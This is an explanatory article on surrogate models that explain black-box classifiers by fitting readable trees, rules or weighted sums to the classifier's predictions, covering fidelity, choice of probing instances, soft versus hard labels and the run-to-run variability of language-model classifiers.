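# Explaining a black-box classifier by training a second model on its predictions

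## How the method works: query, relabel, fit a second model

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that an analyst trains to imitate a complicated one, usually a classifier. A classifier assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. The analyst runs a batch of cases through the classifier, records its outputs, and fits a short decision tree, a list of rules or a weighted sum to those outputs. People then read the tree, rules or weights to try to understand how the classifier behaves. The practice dates from research on neural networks in the 1990s and now appears in official guidance. *Annexe 3*, from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes surrogate models as simpler trees or rule lists that approximate an opaque system. Researchers still disagree about how much people can learn about a classifier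 from its surrogate.

### Classifiers, training and black boxes

A classifier receives each case as an instance, a list of features such as an applicant's income, age and payment history. Engineers usually train the classifier rather than write its rule by hand. A learning algorithm takes past instances with known outcomes, such as whether each applicant repaid, and adjusts the model so that its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The aim, as Craven (1996) explains in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, is a model that also predicts correctly for instances outside the training data. Accuracy is the share of instances for which the output matches the true outcome.

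In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a classifier a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Neural networks are the usual example of complexity. Even the networks of the 1990s were hard to read because they had hundreds or thousands of numerical parameters. Craven adds that the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, and that a concept meaningful to a specialist may correspond to a pattern across many internal units instead of a single unit. A secret credit score, by contrast, could be a short formula. The method described here works the same way in both cases, because the analyst needs only to submit instances and read the outputs.

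### The procedure

Write *b* for the black box, so that *b*(*x*) is its output, or answer, for the instance *x*. The analyst then does four things.

1. Choose a probing set, the instances *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ to put to the black box.
2. Query the black box with each instance and record the answers *b*(*x*₁), …, *b*(*x*ₙ).
3. Pair each instance with its answer. The pairs (*x*ᵢ, *b*(*x*ᵢ)) are the relabelled data, and any true outcomes stay out of them.
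4. Pick a class *C* of readable models, such as small decision trees, and search it for the explainer *c* that minimises

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *S*(*c*(*x*ᵢ), *b*(*x*ᵢ)) + Ω(*c*)

Here *S* measures the disagreement between the two models on one instance. If both output a class, *S* can be 0 when the classes match and 1 when they differ. If both output a number, *S* can be the squared difference. Ω is a penalty that grows with the explainer's complexity.

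Apart from the penalty, this is the formula Burkart and Huber (2020) give for standard supervised learning in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, with the black box's prediction *b*(*x*ᵢ) in place of the true outcome *y*ᵢ. They control readability only through the choice of class, for example by admitting only decision trees of depth 3. The penalty comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They let Ω either rise gradually with the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights, or jump to infinity past a fixed limit, which has the same effect as using a smaller class. Their formula also gives more weight to instances near one case of interest, which produces a local explainer, valid only near that case. A global explainer, meant to cover the black box's whole range of inputs, can weight all instances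 equally.

The right size of the penalty depends on a judgement about the reader, so it can't be determined mathematically. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a comparison in which one user found 41 rules overwhelming and another patiently worked through 29,050. They also point out that the explainer can use different features from the black box. A text classifier may turn words into long vectors of numbers that people can't interpret, while the explainer uses the presence or absence of each word.

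### Eight loan applicants

In an invented example, a bank has trained a classifier on earlier loans, and an analyst runs it on eight applicants, each described by two yes/no features. The bank knows how these eight loans turned out, but the analyst fits a decision tree only to the classifier's predictions.

| Applicant | Steady job | Earlier missed payment | True outcome | Black box's answer | Tree's output |
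|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | repaid | repay | repay |
| 2 | yes | no | repaid | repay | repay |
| 3 | yes | yes | repaid | **default** | **default** |
| 4 | yes | yes | repaid | **default** | **default** |
| 5 | no | no | defaulted | default | default |
| 6 | no | no | defaulted | default | default |
| 7 | no | yes | defaulted | default | default |
| 8 | no | yes | defaulted | default | default |

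The black box is wrong about applicants 3 and 4, who had steady jobs and repaid despite an earlier missed payment, so its accuracy is six out of eight, or 75%. The tree fitted to its predictions outputs "default" for any applicant who has missed a payment before. For the rest, it outputs "repay" if the applicant has a steady job and "default" otherwise. Its fidelity, the degree to which its outputs match the black box's, is 100% on this set because the two match on all eight rows. Its accuracy is also 75%, because it repeats both mistakes.

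The second model should repeat the black box's errors. A tree fitted to the true outcomes would contain a single question, whether the applicant has a steady job, and would be right every time. But it would describe the black box less well, agreeing with it on only six rows. It would also leave out missed payments, although applicants 1 and 3 differ in nothing else and receive opposite answers from the black box. The bank's customers would learn from this tree who repays, but not why the bank turned down applicant 3. *Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022) lists as a caveat of global surrogates that the fitting takes no account of how well the black box predicts actual outcomes. A loan officer who reads the two-question tree may therefore draw conclusions about the classifier, but not about borrowers.

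This table also shows the effect of the penalty. Each tree's score is 1/8 for every disagreement with the black box plus λ, set by the analyst, for every question. The procedure picks the tree with the lowest score. A tree with no questions that always outputs "default" disagrees with the black box twice, so it scores 0.25. Adding any one question still leaves two disagreements, for a score of 0.25 + λ. The two-question tree has no disagreements and scores 2λ, which is the lowest score when λ is below 0.125. Above that value, the procedure returns "always default" as the explanation, even though the black box is unchanged.

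The example is unrealistically easy because the eight applicants cover all four combinations of the two yes/no features, and so reveal the black box's behaviour on every possible input. Twenty such features allow more than a million combinations, and a probing set of a few thousand instances leaves nearly all of them untested.

### Reverse engineering, with and without a look inside

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call this procedure reverse engineering because the analyst can observe only the black box's inputs and outputs. They define fidelity like accuracy, but measured against the black box's answers instead of the real values. In their scheme, the procedure can serve several purposes. The *model explanation problem* is to find a readable model that mimics the whole black box, and the *outcome explanation problem* is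 to give only the reasons for its answer on one instance. The *inspection problem* is to show some aspect of the black box's behaviour in a picture or text, without a second classifier.

The survey also separates methods by the access they need. A method is "generalizable" if it only queries the black box, and "not generalizable" if it uses internal details. For example, a technique that relies on the distance between the trees of a random forest (a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees) cannot explain a neural network, which has no trees. Several techniques published as ways to explain neural networks still count as generalizable, because they only query the network and so would work on any classifier. Older literature calls the two kinds "pedagogical" and "decompositional", respectively.

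Guidotti and colleagues set aside two complications because they found too little written about them. An analyst may have only a fixed file of past decisions, with no permission to submit new instances, and may not know every feature that the black box receives. Both are common for outsiders. For example, a journalist with a thousand leaked loan decisions can fit a tree to them, but cannot submit new applicants to the black box to test a doubtful branch.

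The idea of learning from a network's answers arose as a way to avoid searching through too many possible rules. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers extracted if-then rules from neural networks by generating candidate rules and testing them against the network. Craven calculates that *n* yes/no features allow 3ⁿ possible rules of the form "if this and this, then that", because each feature can be a yes, a no, or absent from the rule. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion candidates. Researchers limited the length of the rules to keep the search manageable, but this risked missing longer valid rules.

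Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem. A trained network can label new examples with little computation, so an algorithm can learn rules from those examples in the usual way. Their 1996 paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, applied the idea to decision trees with an algorithm called TREPAN. They noted that TREPAN could describe other opaque classifiers equally well, because it used the network only to answer queries.

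Ribeiro and colleagues made the general case for such methods in 2016, calling them "model-agnostic". With them, developers can choose whatever classifier performs best, replace it later without teaching users a new kind of explanation, and compare different types of classifier in the same terms. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that a global explainer of a very complex model may be unreadable or too simple to represent the model, and that a black box may be unacceptable, however good the explainer, where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

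### Similar procedures with other aims

Training a readable model on the true outcomes, which Guidotti and colleagues call transparent box design, requires no black box. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions it should replace explaining black boxes. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. Her examples include COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, which predicts re-arrest no more accurately than a three-rule model based on age and past crimes. Ribeiro and colleagues take the opposing view, using the example of judging the sentiment of a sentence, where the vocabulary is too large for any short set of rules. The two positions are compatible to the extent that they concern different data, but both are about which classifier to build. If someone has already been refused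 a loan based on a black box's prediction, training a better model would not explain that refusal.

**Compressing a large model into a faster one.** Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained small models to replace large ensembles where storage or computing power is scarce, as in hearing aids. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the approach and called it distillation. On a test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large network's probabilities reduced its errors to 74. The steps look the same as those above, but the small model doesn't have to be understandable to people, and this one still had two layers of 800 units each.

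The treatment of mistakes also differs. Hinton and colleagues got better results by mixing the true labels back into the training, because when a small model cannot match the large one exactly, it helps to err towards the correct answer. In an explainer, this mixing would be a defect. If the analyst gives the true outcomes more than half the weight in the loan data, the best-fitting tree predicts repayment for applicants 3 and 4, which hides the behaviour the analyst wanted to find.

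**Copying a model to use the copy.** *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) defines a copy as the closest possible replica of a classifier's decision boundary, the border in the space of inputs where its answer changes. *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018) applies this to lending, using random synthetic applicants labelled by the original model to train a copy good enough to replace it. The owner of a copy may want it to be readable, fairer, or easier to put into production. If it doesn't have to be readable, it can have as much capacity as it needs, and *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019) notes that with enough capacity a copy can always reach zero error on the labelled points. An explainer restricted to models a person can read cannot always do this, so some disagreement with the black box is normal, and the analyst has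 to decide how much is tolerable.

The best-known way to plot how a classifier's output changes with one input is the partial dependence plot, which *Chapter 8 Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, from Molnar's textbook, defines as the expected prediction once all other features are averaged out. For the loan data, the analyst gives all eight applicants a steady job, leaves their payment records unchanged, and queries the black box again. It predicts repayment for four of them. When the analyst removes the job from all eight, it predicts repayment for none. The plot therefore rises from 0 without a job to 0.5 with one, but unlike the tree, it does not show which applicants with a job the black box predicts will repay. The plot is also not a classifier, so it gives no prediction for a ninth applicant to compare with the black box's.

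Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe surrogate models as a mixture of two older strategies. The analyst queries the black box, as in a sensitivity analysis, and then interprets the parts of a readable model, as a statistician interprets regression weights. Those parts belong to the readable model. In the loan example, the two questions are part of the tree, and the bank's classifier may reach the same eight answers by a quite different calculation.

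## Choosing the instances to put to the black box

To build a probing set, an analyst can reuse the black box's training data, collect new data from the setting where people use it, or take instances from a log of its past decisions. If the black box accepts new queries, the analyst can also invent instances, either all at once or one at a time, using earlier predictions to choose the next. Access and cost often determine the choice. But the probing set also affects the explanation, so two analysts who query the same black box with different sets can reach different explanations without either making a mistake.

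### How the mix of instances changes the explanation

Suppose a black box approves a loan only if the applicant has both a high income and long employment. In the probing set, a share *p* of applicants have a high income and a share *q* have long employment. The two features are independent, so the black box approves a share *pq*. The analyst wants the simplest explainer, a decision tree with a single question.

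Many tree-learning algorithms pick the question that leaves the lowest Gini impurity. The Gini impurity of a group is the probability that two members, drawn at random with replacement, received different answers from the black box. If the black box approved a share *r* of the group, the impurity is 2*r*(1 − *r*), which is 0 when everyone received the same answer and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided. Each question divides the applicants into two groups, and the impurity it leaves is the average of the two groups' impurities, weighted by size.

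A question about income puts a share 1 − *p* of applicants in the low-income group. The black box refuses all of them, so the impurity there is 0. It approves a share *q* of the high-income group, so the impurity there is 2*q*(1 − *q*). Weighted by the group's size *p*, the score is 2*pq*(1 − *q*). By the same reasoning, the score for a question about employment is 2*pq*(1 − *p*). Income has the lower score when *p* is smaller than *q*. The algorithm therefore first splits on the feature whose favourable value is rarer, although the black box treats the two features alike.

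Two probing sets of 100 applicants show the effect:

| Income | Employment | Black box's answer | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | long | approve | 40 | 40 |
| high | short | refuse | 10 | 40 |
| low | long | refuse | 40 | 10 |
| low | short | refuse | 10 | 10 |

In set A, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8. The impurity is 0.16 after a question about income and 0.40 after one about employment, so the tree approves everyone with a high income. It disagrees with the black box only about the ten high earners with short employment, so its fidelity is 90%. In set B the shares are reversed, so the tree approves everyone with long employment, again with 90% fidelity. Readers of the first tree learn that loans depend on income, while readers of the second learn that they depend on employment.

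Each tree's fidelity falls to 60% on the other set. A tree with two questions would match the black box perfectly on both sets, so the conflict arises only because the analyst limited the tree to a size smaller than the black box's rule. Readable explainers of complex classifiers are usually smaller than the classifier's rule too.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, observed a similar effect with a neural network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. Their explainer was a weighted sum of the objects that people had labelled in each photograph. They fitted it separately on two collections, ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and Pascal (10,103). For the class "hockey arena", the objects with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was important for cornfields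 only with Pascal, where dogs appear in 12% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. Differences in how people labelled the two collections may explain some of these results. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of images is responsible, and advise analysts to choose a set of images that resembles the black box's training data.

Matching the distribution of each feature separately is not enough. *Do not explain without context* (2021) compares two datasets that have nearly the same distribution for every variable. The same classifier's partial dependence plots look quite different on the two datasets, and an auditor could see a rising trend or no trend depending on which dataset was used. The paper recommends checking such plots on several datasets, such as the training and test data.

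Whoever chooses the instances also has some power over the explanation. According to *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), there are no clear criteria for choosing an appropriate dataset in areas such as credit lending, and the creator of the system makes many of the choices that shape its explanations. A lender who would rather tell customers about employment than income could use set B and truthfully report 90% fidelity.

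### Training data and fresh data

The black box's own training data contain realistic instances in realistic proportions. However, the analyst needs the owner's cooperation to use them, and Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) note in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that the data may not be accessible at all. A flexible classifier may also have memorised the outcomes of its training instances, so its predictions for them can differ from its predictions for similar instances it was not trained on.

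Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, compared reusing the original model's training data with using new data. They split the training photographs in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into two halves and trained the original networks on one half. They then trained new networks on the originals' predictions for that half, the half the originals had not seen, or both. On test photographs, networks trained on the unseen half agreed with the originals more often than those trained on the reused half, and networks trained on both agreed most often.

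The differences were small, however, and the best agreement was only about 85%. Stanton and colleagues concluded that the choice of data was not the main obstacle, because training often failed to make the new network match the original even on the photographs used for fitting. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports agreement below 100% across several datasets and dataset sizes. These experiments support using fresh data where it is available. But they used neural networks as the second model, and a small decision tree has different difficulties, so they don't show how much an explainer would gain.

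Fresh data are easier to get here than in ordinary machine learning, because nobody has to find out the true outcomes. A bank can run this month's applicants through the black box without waiting years to see who repays. Relying on these applicants assumes that future ones will resemble them. If the population changes from set A to set B, the income tree's fidelity drops from 90% to 60%, even though the black box is the same.

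Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, address this by choosing the explainer with the highest worst-case fidelity across a range of shifts in the data. In their experiments, this made explanations substantially more robust without lowering fidelity on the original data. The analyst still has to decide in advance which shifts are plausible.

### A log of past decisions

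In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed a method for outsiders who have only a log of the black box's scores. It fits a readable model to those scores and makes no new queries. They first tested it on a known formula that scores police stops by the likelihood that the person has a weapon. The formula adds 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. They applied the formula to 126,457 stops recorded in New York in 2012, and the readable model recovered the three weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. So a log can be enough if it is large and the black box is simple.

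They then used the method on COMPAS, the re-arrest score, with records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained from a Florida county. Only 3% of the people in these records were between 18 and 20, and only 0.5% were over 70, so few records show how COMPAS scores people that old.

A log may also lack features that the black box received. Tan and colleagues test for this by fitting one model to the recorded scores and another to the true outcomes, using the same features. If the log lacks a feature that the black box used and that helps to predict outcomes, both models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The test suggested that the ProPublica data probably lack one or more important features used by COMPAS. It can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but doesn't help to predict outcomes, and an auditor might be especially interested in such a feature.

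Two explanations may fit even a complete log equally well. Suppose every high earner in a bank's log has long employment and every low earner has short employment. A tree that splits only on income then matches the black box perfectly on that log, and so does a tree that splits only on length of employment. A longer log with the same pattern would not distinguish them. A postcode that correlates with income could replace it in the same way.

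### Invented instances

An analyst who can query the black box can test whether a high income is sufficient for approval by inventing an applicant with a high income and short employment. The black box refuses this applicant, so a high income is not sufficient. It also refuses a second invented applicant with a low income and long employment, so long employment is not sufficient either. Real data might never contain either applicant.

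An analyst who invents the instances may need no data, only the range of each feature. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) copy classifiers this way, spreading up to a million points evenly over the space of possible inputs. The method assumes that the black box's behaviour is worth describing everywhere in that space. In most fields, much of the space contains no real cases. An even spread over age and years of employment includes 20-year-olds who have worked for 30 years. The black box will return an answer for such a person, but it was not trained on any information about what the answer should be, and no customer will ever receive it. An explainer limited to a few questions may use some of them to describe these answers.

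A copy's agreement with the original on invented instances does not guarantee agreement on real ones. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* tests ways of inventing instances. For a dataset of Indian liver patients, a copy trained on ten million random points disagreed with the original on 8% of such points but on 38.5% of the real data, both averaged over the classes. For most of the other five datasets, disagreement on real data was close to zero, so invented instances often work well. Jiménez and Pujol measure their copies' fidelity on evenly spread points and their accuracy on real test data.

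Stanton and colleagues found that adding realistic photographs from an image generator increased agreement with the original network, while adding noise and unrelated images gave worse results on every measure than ordinary cropping and flipping.

A similar problem can occur when a language model chooses the queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra invented stroke patients and looked for problems in models that predict death or disability. When a program tested the models on real patients' data, about 15% of the problems it could check did not appear. Liu and Yang suggest that some of these problems may occur only with the invented patients.

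Researchers have tried to make invented instances more realistic. Explanations of image classifiers often come from photographs with patches blanked out, which look unlike anything in the training data. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) instead fills the patches with content drawn from the statistics of natural images. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) objects that generative models may not produce realistic instances. Discarding the least realistic instances is also only a partial solution, because it treats all the rest alike.

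More realistic instances make it harder to separate features that occur together. Even a perfect generator, if it had learned from data in which high earners always have long employment, would never produce the high earner with short employment who broke the tie above. An analyst who wants to describe the decisions that customers actually receive should stay close to real data. To find out whether the black box uses income or employment, the analyst needs unusual combinations, and has to judge whether the black box's predictions for them mean anything.

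### Rare regions

Suppose the black box behaves oddly in a region that contains 1 in 10,000 of the instances it normally receives. If *n* probes are drawn independently at random from the same population, the probability that they all miss the region is 0.9999ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*n*/10,000). That probability is about 0.37 with 10,000 probes and about 0.05 with 30,000.

Finding the region doesn't guarantee that it will appear in the explanation. About three of 30,000 probes will land there, so a tree that ignores the region disagrees with the black box on only about three instances, which adds 0.0001 to its score. If the analyst adds a penalty for each extra question, as in the example of the eight applicants, any penalty above 0.0001 keeps the region out of the tree.

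Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 clinical models, and a language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. When the flaw was wrongly low predictions for a group of patients, that group made up between 6% and 13% of all patients. A random sample of 100 patients would include nobody from a 6% group only about once in 500 attempts. The result is therefore good evidence about flaws that affect this many patients, but not about a flaw that affects one patient in 10,000.

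There are usually far too many possible instances to query them all, so some uncertainty remains. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) explains single decisions with short rules, such as "stable income and low debt, therefore approve". Measuring exactly how often a rule fails would require querying every combination of values for the features it leaves out. With 30 yes/no features and a rule that mentions three, there are about 134 million combinations. Koriche and colleagues therefore draw instances at random from a stated distribution and estimate the rule's error under that distribution.

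Choosing queries more cleverly does not always reduce the number needed. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) considers the search for a single accepted input among all 2^*d* combinations of *d* yes/no features. Each rejected input rules out only one candidate, so in the worst case the analyst has to try all but one of them, whatever the order. That takes 2^*d* − 1 queries, or 1,048,575 for 20 features. For 40 features, it would take almost 35 years at a thousand queries a second.

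An approximate answer takes far less work. With 20 features, Angluin's argument requires about 3,400 random draws to be 95% confident of an answer that is wrong on less than 1% of instances. But that error rate applies only to instances from the distribution that supplied the draws. If none of the draws is accepted, her method guesses one of the untried inputs. The guess will usually be wrong, but it counts as approximately correct because both the guessed input and the true one are rare. An explainer that always outputs "refuse" would also have nearly perfect fidelity, even though it would miss the only input the black box accepts.

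### Choosing each instance in light of earlier answers

Searching for a single accepted input is slow because a refusal gives the analyst no information about any other input. Many classifiers are more regular, so the analyst can use fewer queries by choosing each one after seeing the previous answers.

Angluin gives an efficient method for finding rules that approve any applicant with at least one sufficient combination of favourable features, where no feature counts against the applicant. The analyst starts with an approved applicant who has, for example, 20 favourable features. The analyst then removes the features one at a time, querying the black box after each removal and putting the feature back if the black box no longer approves. After at most 20 queries, the remaining features form one of the sufficient combinations. For the loan rule at the start of this section, they are a high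 income and long employment, whatever the values of *p* and *q*.

This finds one sufficient combination, but there may be others. Angluin's full method relies on a teacher who supplies a counterexample whenever the proposed rule is wrong, and she proves that without counterexamples some rules of this kind again require exponentially many queries. A black box doesn't supply counterexamples, so the analyst has to look for them by trying random instances, and may miss rare ones. Some instances are also hard to construct. Angluin points out that a learning system may have trouble producing a simulated X-ray with exactly the features being tested.

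For numerical features, the analyst can search for the value at which the prediction changes. If the black box rejects an applicant with no income and approves an otherwise identical applicant who earns 100,000, the analyst can query the midpoint, keep the half in which the prediction changes, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the threshold to a range of less than 100. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* uses such a search to find a first point on the boundary, then takes small steps back and forth across it. This worked well when the second model was a simple weighted sum. For decision trees, random sampling did better, perhaps because a tree needs instances in every region, not only near the boundary. The paper still advises against random sampling when one class occupies a much smaller part of the space than the others.

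Laugel and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations of single decisions. They search outwards from the instance being explained until the black box's prediction changes, then draw their probing set around that point. On a credit dataset, the resulting explainers averaged 0.85 in local fidelity. Explainers fitted to instances from the whole input space, with more weight on those close to the one being explained, averaged 0.67.

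Decision trees also benefit from new instances because they run out of data as they grow. Each question divides the remaining instances, so if 404 patients split evenly at every step, only about 13 are left in each group after five questions. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) fits a probability distribution to the training data and, for each branch, draws new instances from the part of the distribution that falls in that branch. On all twelve problems in the paper's comparison, the resulting trees had higher fidelity than those from a standard algorithm that used only the existing data. TREPAN also generates new instances as its tree grows.

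The extra instances also made the explanations more repeatable. Bastani and colleagues built ten trees for the same diabetes classifier. With 20,000 instances per question, two trees had the same question in the same position 67% of the time, compared with 25% for an older method. The older method draws instances from the whole distribution and discards any that don't belong in the branch, which leaves few for the deeper questions.

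But adding more instances does not remove the effect of the mix of instances. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of instances grows, their tree approaches the one that unlimited data from the fitted distribution would produce. If half the applicants in that distribution have a high income and four-fifths have long employment, the tree's first question will be about income, however many queries the analyst makes.

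## What the method assumes about the black box's answers

An analyst measuring fidelity counts every answer from the black box as correct. This is reasonable if each answer carries enough information, would be the same if the query were repeated, depends only on features the analyst can see, and matches what a real customer would receive. A large language model that a company uses as a classifier may meet none of these conditions, while a short program that adds up points on an application form can meet all four.

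### Hard labels and soft labels

Most classifiers compute a score for each class (a soft label) and output the class with the highest score (a hard label). Loan applicants with 0.51 and 0.99 probabilities of repaying both get the hard label "repay", although a slightly lower income could change the first applicant's label to "default" and would probably not change the second's.

Suppose a bank's classifier gives these probabilities of repayment:

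| Steady job | Earlier missed payment | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.95 | repay |
| yes | yes | 0.55 | repay |
| no | no | 0.45 | default |
| no | yes | 0.05 | default |

A tree fitted to the hard labels can match every answer with a single split on the job, so its readers would conclude that missed payments don't matter. A weighted sum fitted to the soft labels starts at 0.05, adds 0.50 for a steady job and adds 0.40 for a clean payment record. It reproduces all four probabilities and shows that a missed payment matters almost as much as a job. If the bank later requires a probability of 0.6, it will start refusing the applicants in the second row, which readers could predict from the weighted sum but not from the tree.

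An explainer trained on soft labels can also get the black box's decisions wrong. Suppose applicants fall into four income bands of equal size, with repayment probabilities of 0.02, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, and the analyst limits the tree to one split. The tree with the smallest squared error separates the lowest band from the rest, because the probability jumps most there. It assigns the other three bands their average, 0.53, so it predicts repayment for the second band, while the black box predicts default. A tree fitted to the hard labels would split between the second and third bands and match every decision. Soft labels are therefore more useful for finding out what changes the score, and hard labels for finding out what determines the decision.

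The scale of the soft label also affects which cases influence the explainer most. Analysts often use log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.04 for a probability of 0.51 and 4.6 for 0.99. A rise from 0.98 to 0.999 adds 3.0 to the log-odds, more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds 2.2. Fitting an explainer to log-odds therefore gives much of the weight to cases where the black box's predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

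The black box's owner decides whether outsiders see any scores. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the interfaces to most widely used language models release, at best, the logarithms of the probabilities of a few likely next tokens (words or parts of words). For a yes/no question, these can be enough to calculate the log-odds, by subtracting the logarithm for "no" from the one for "yes". The Claude and GPT-5 families release no probabilities, so an analyst gets only hard labels from them.

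Chlenski and colleagues also show how much information hard labels can leave out. They compared the log-odds of two language models, Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, on true-or-false questions. Over all questions, the squared correlation was 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. When they separated the questions by correct answer, it fell to 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. Much of the overall correlation came from the models giving the same answers, and their confidence in those answers was less similar.

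An analyst with only hard labels can still recover some of this information. For a numerical feature, the halving search described earlier shows how far the value must move before the label changes. If the black box's answers are partly random, the analyst can also repeat a query and count how often each label comes back. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), researchers had a language model classify 3,850 passages from UK police incident logs five times each, so that changes in a passage's label would show where the model was unsure. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each token with the probability it has assigned to that token, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

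Five answers give only a rough soft label. If the model picks a label 90% of the time, all five answers will agree on it in 59% of cases, and its label for the passage will look certain. A temperature below 1 also exaggerates the model's confidence. At 0.7, a model with a probability of 0.60 for one of two labels picks that label about 64% of the time.

### Answers that change

Variation in the black box's answers to the same instance limits how closely any explainer can match it. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the black box gives its most frequent answer to the instance *x*. A fixed explainer always gives *x* the same label, so it matches a new answer with probability at most *q*(*x*), and its expected fidelity is at most the average of *q*(*x*) over all instances. If that average is 95%, even an explainer that always predicts the most frequent answer will match only 95% of new answers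 on average.

Researchers more often measure how frequently two runs agree. This figure is lower than the ceiling because either run can depart from the usual answer. With two classes and *q* = 0.95 for every instance, two independent runs agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. For any number of classes, if two independent runs agree at a rate *a*, the ceiling lies between *a* and √*a*. This is because the agreement rate on one instance is the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible answers, which lies between the square of the largest probability and the largest probability itself.

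In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) measured how consistently commercial language models answer repeated requests. Each of 70 requests contained a requirement and public documents about a blood glucose meter, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent every request five times in one day to each of 14 deployments, where a deployment is one model reached through one company's service. Depending on the deployment, between 0 and 18 requests received different labels across the five runs. In the least stable deployment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure service, two runs of the same request gave different labels 13.7% of the time. The highest rate at which an explainer could match that deployment's answers to these requests is therefore between 86% and 93%.

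Setting the temperature to 0 should remove the randomness, but eight of the deployments rejected that setting and four others accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 but still changed its label on 4 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's own interface, and on none through Amazon's service. That difference could be chance. The full text of the answers varied on 31 requests through one service and 2 through the other, and that difference is very unlikely to be chance.

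One cause is that servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change how the computer rounds its sums. Suzuki ran an openly available model, Gemma 4 31B, on a dedicated server with eight senders making requests at once. The label changed on 5 of the 70 requests, but every output was identical when the software made each calculation independent of the batch.

Other studies found smaller variation at temperature 0. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a language model that judged scientific questions agreed with its earlier labels 96.7% of the time in one repeat and 93.3% in another. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), models sorted German survey answers into categories twice. Mistral NeMo gave identical results both times, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave nearly identical ones. Temperature makes a large difference for some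 models. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), raising it from 0 to 1.5 reduced Mistral Large's consistency over three runs from 0.973 to 0.828 on one task and from 0.911 to 0.611 on another.

A classifier's accuracy can stay the same between runs even when its answers change. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) reports that the accuracy of five open models hardly varied over five runs at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of at most 0.008. But a model that sorts websites into two classes could classify 90 of 100 sites correctly in each of two runs and make ten different mistakes each time, so the runs would agree on only 80 sites. Changes are unlikely to cancel out this neatly repeatedly, so the models were probably quite stable. An analyst who wants to know the ceiling on the second model's agreement with the black box still has to compare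 the black box's answers one by one across runs.

**Repeated queries.** The analyst can query each instance several times and use the majority answer as its label. If the black box gives its usual answer 95% of the time and its answers are independent, the majority answer is the usual one 99.3% of the time with three queries and 99.9% with five. For an instance that gets its usual answer only 60% of the time, five queries raise the figure to just 68%. Repeats also leave fewer queries for new instances, which may be more useful when most answers are stable.

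A majority label makes the fitting more reliable, but it does not raise the limit on how often the explainer can match the answers customers receive, because each customer still gets a single answer. An explainer could match 99% of the majority labels but only 94% of the answers people actually get, so it helps to report both figures. The analyst should also spread the repeats over several days. In Suzuki's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each request the same label in all five runs on a given day, but one or two requests, depending on the service, got a different label on the second day.

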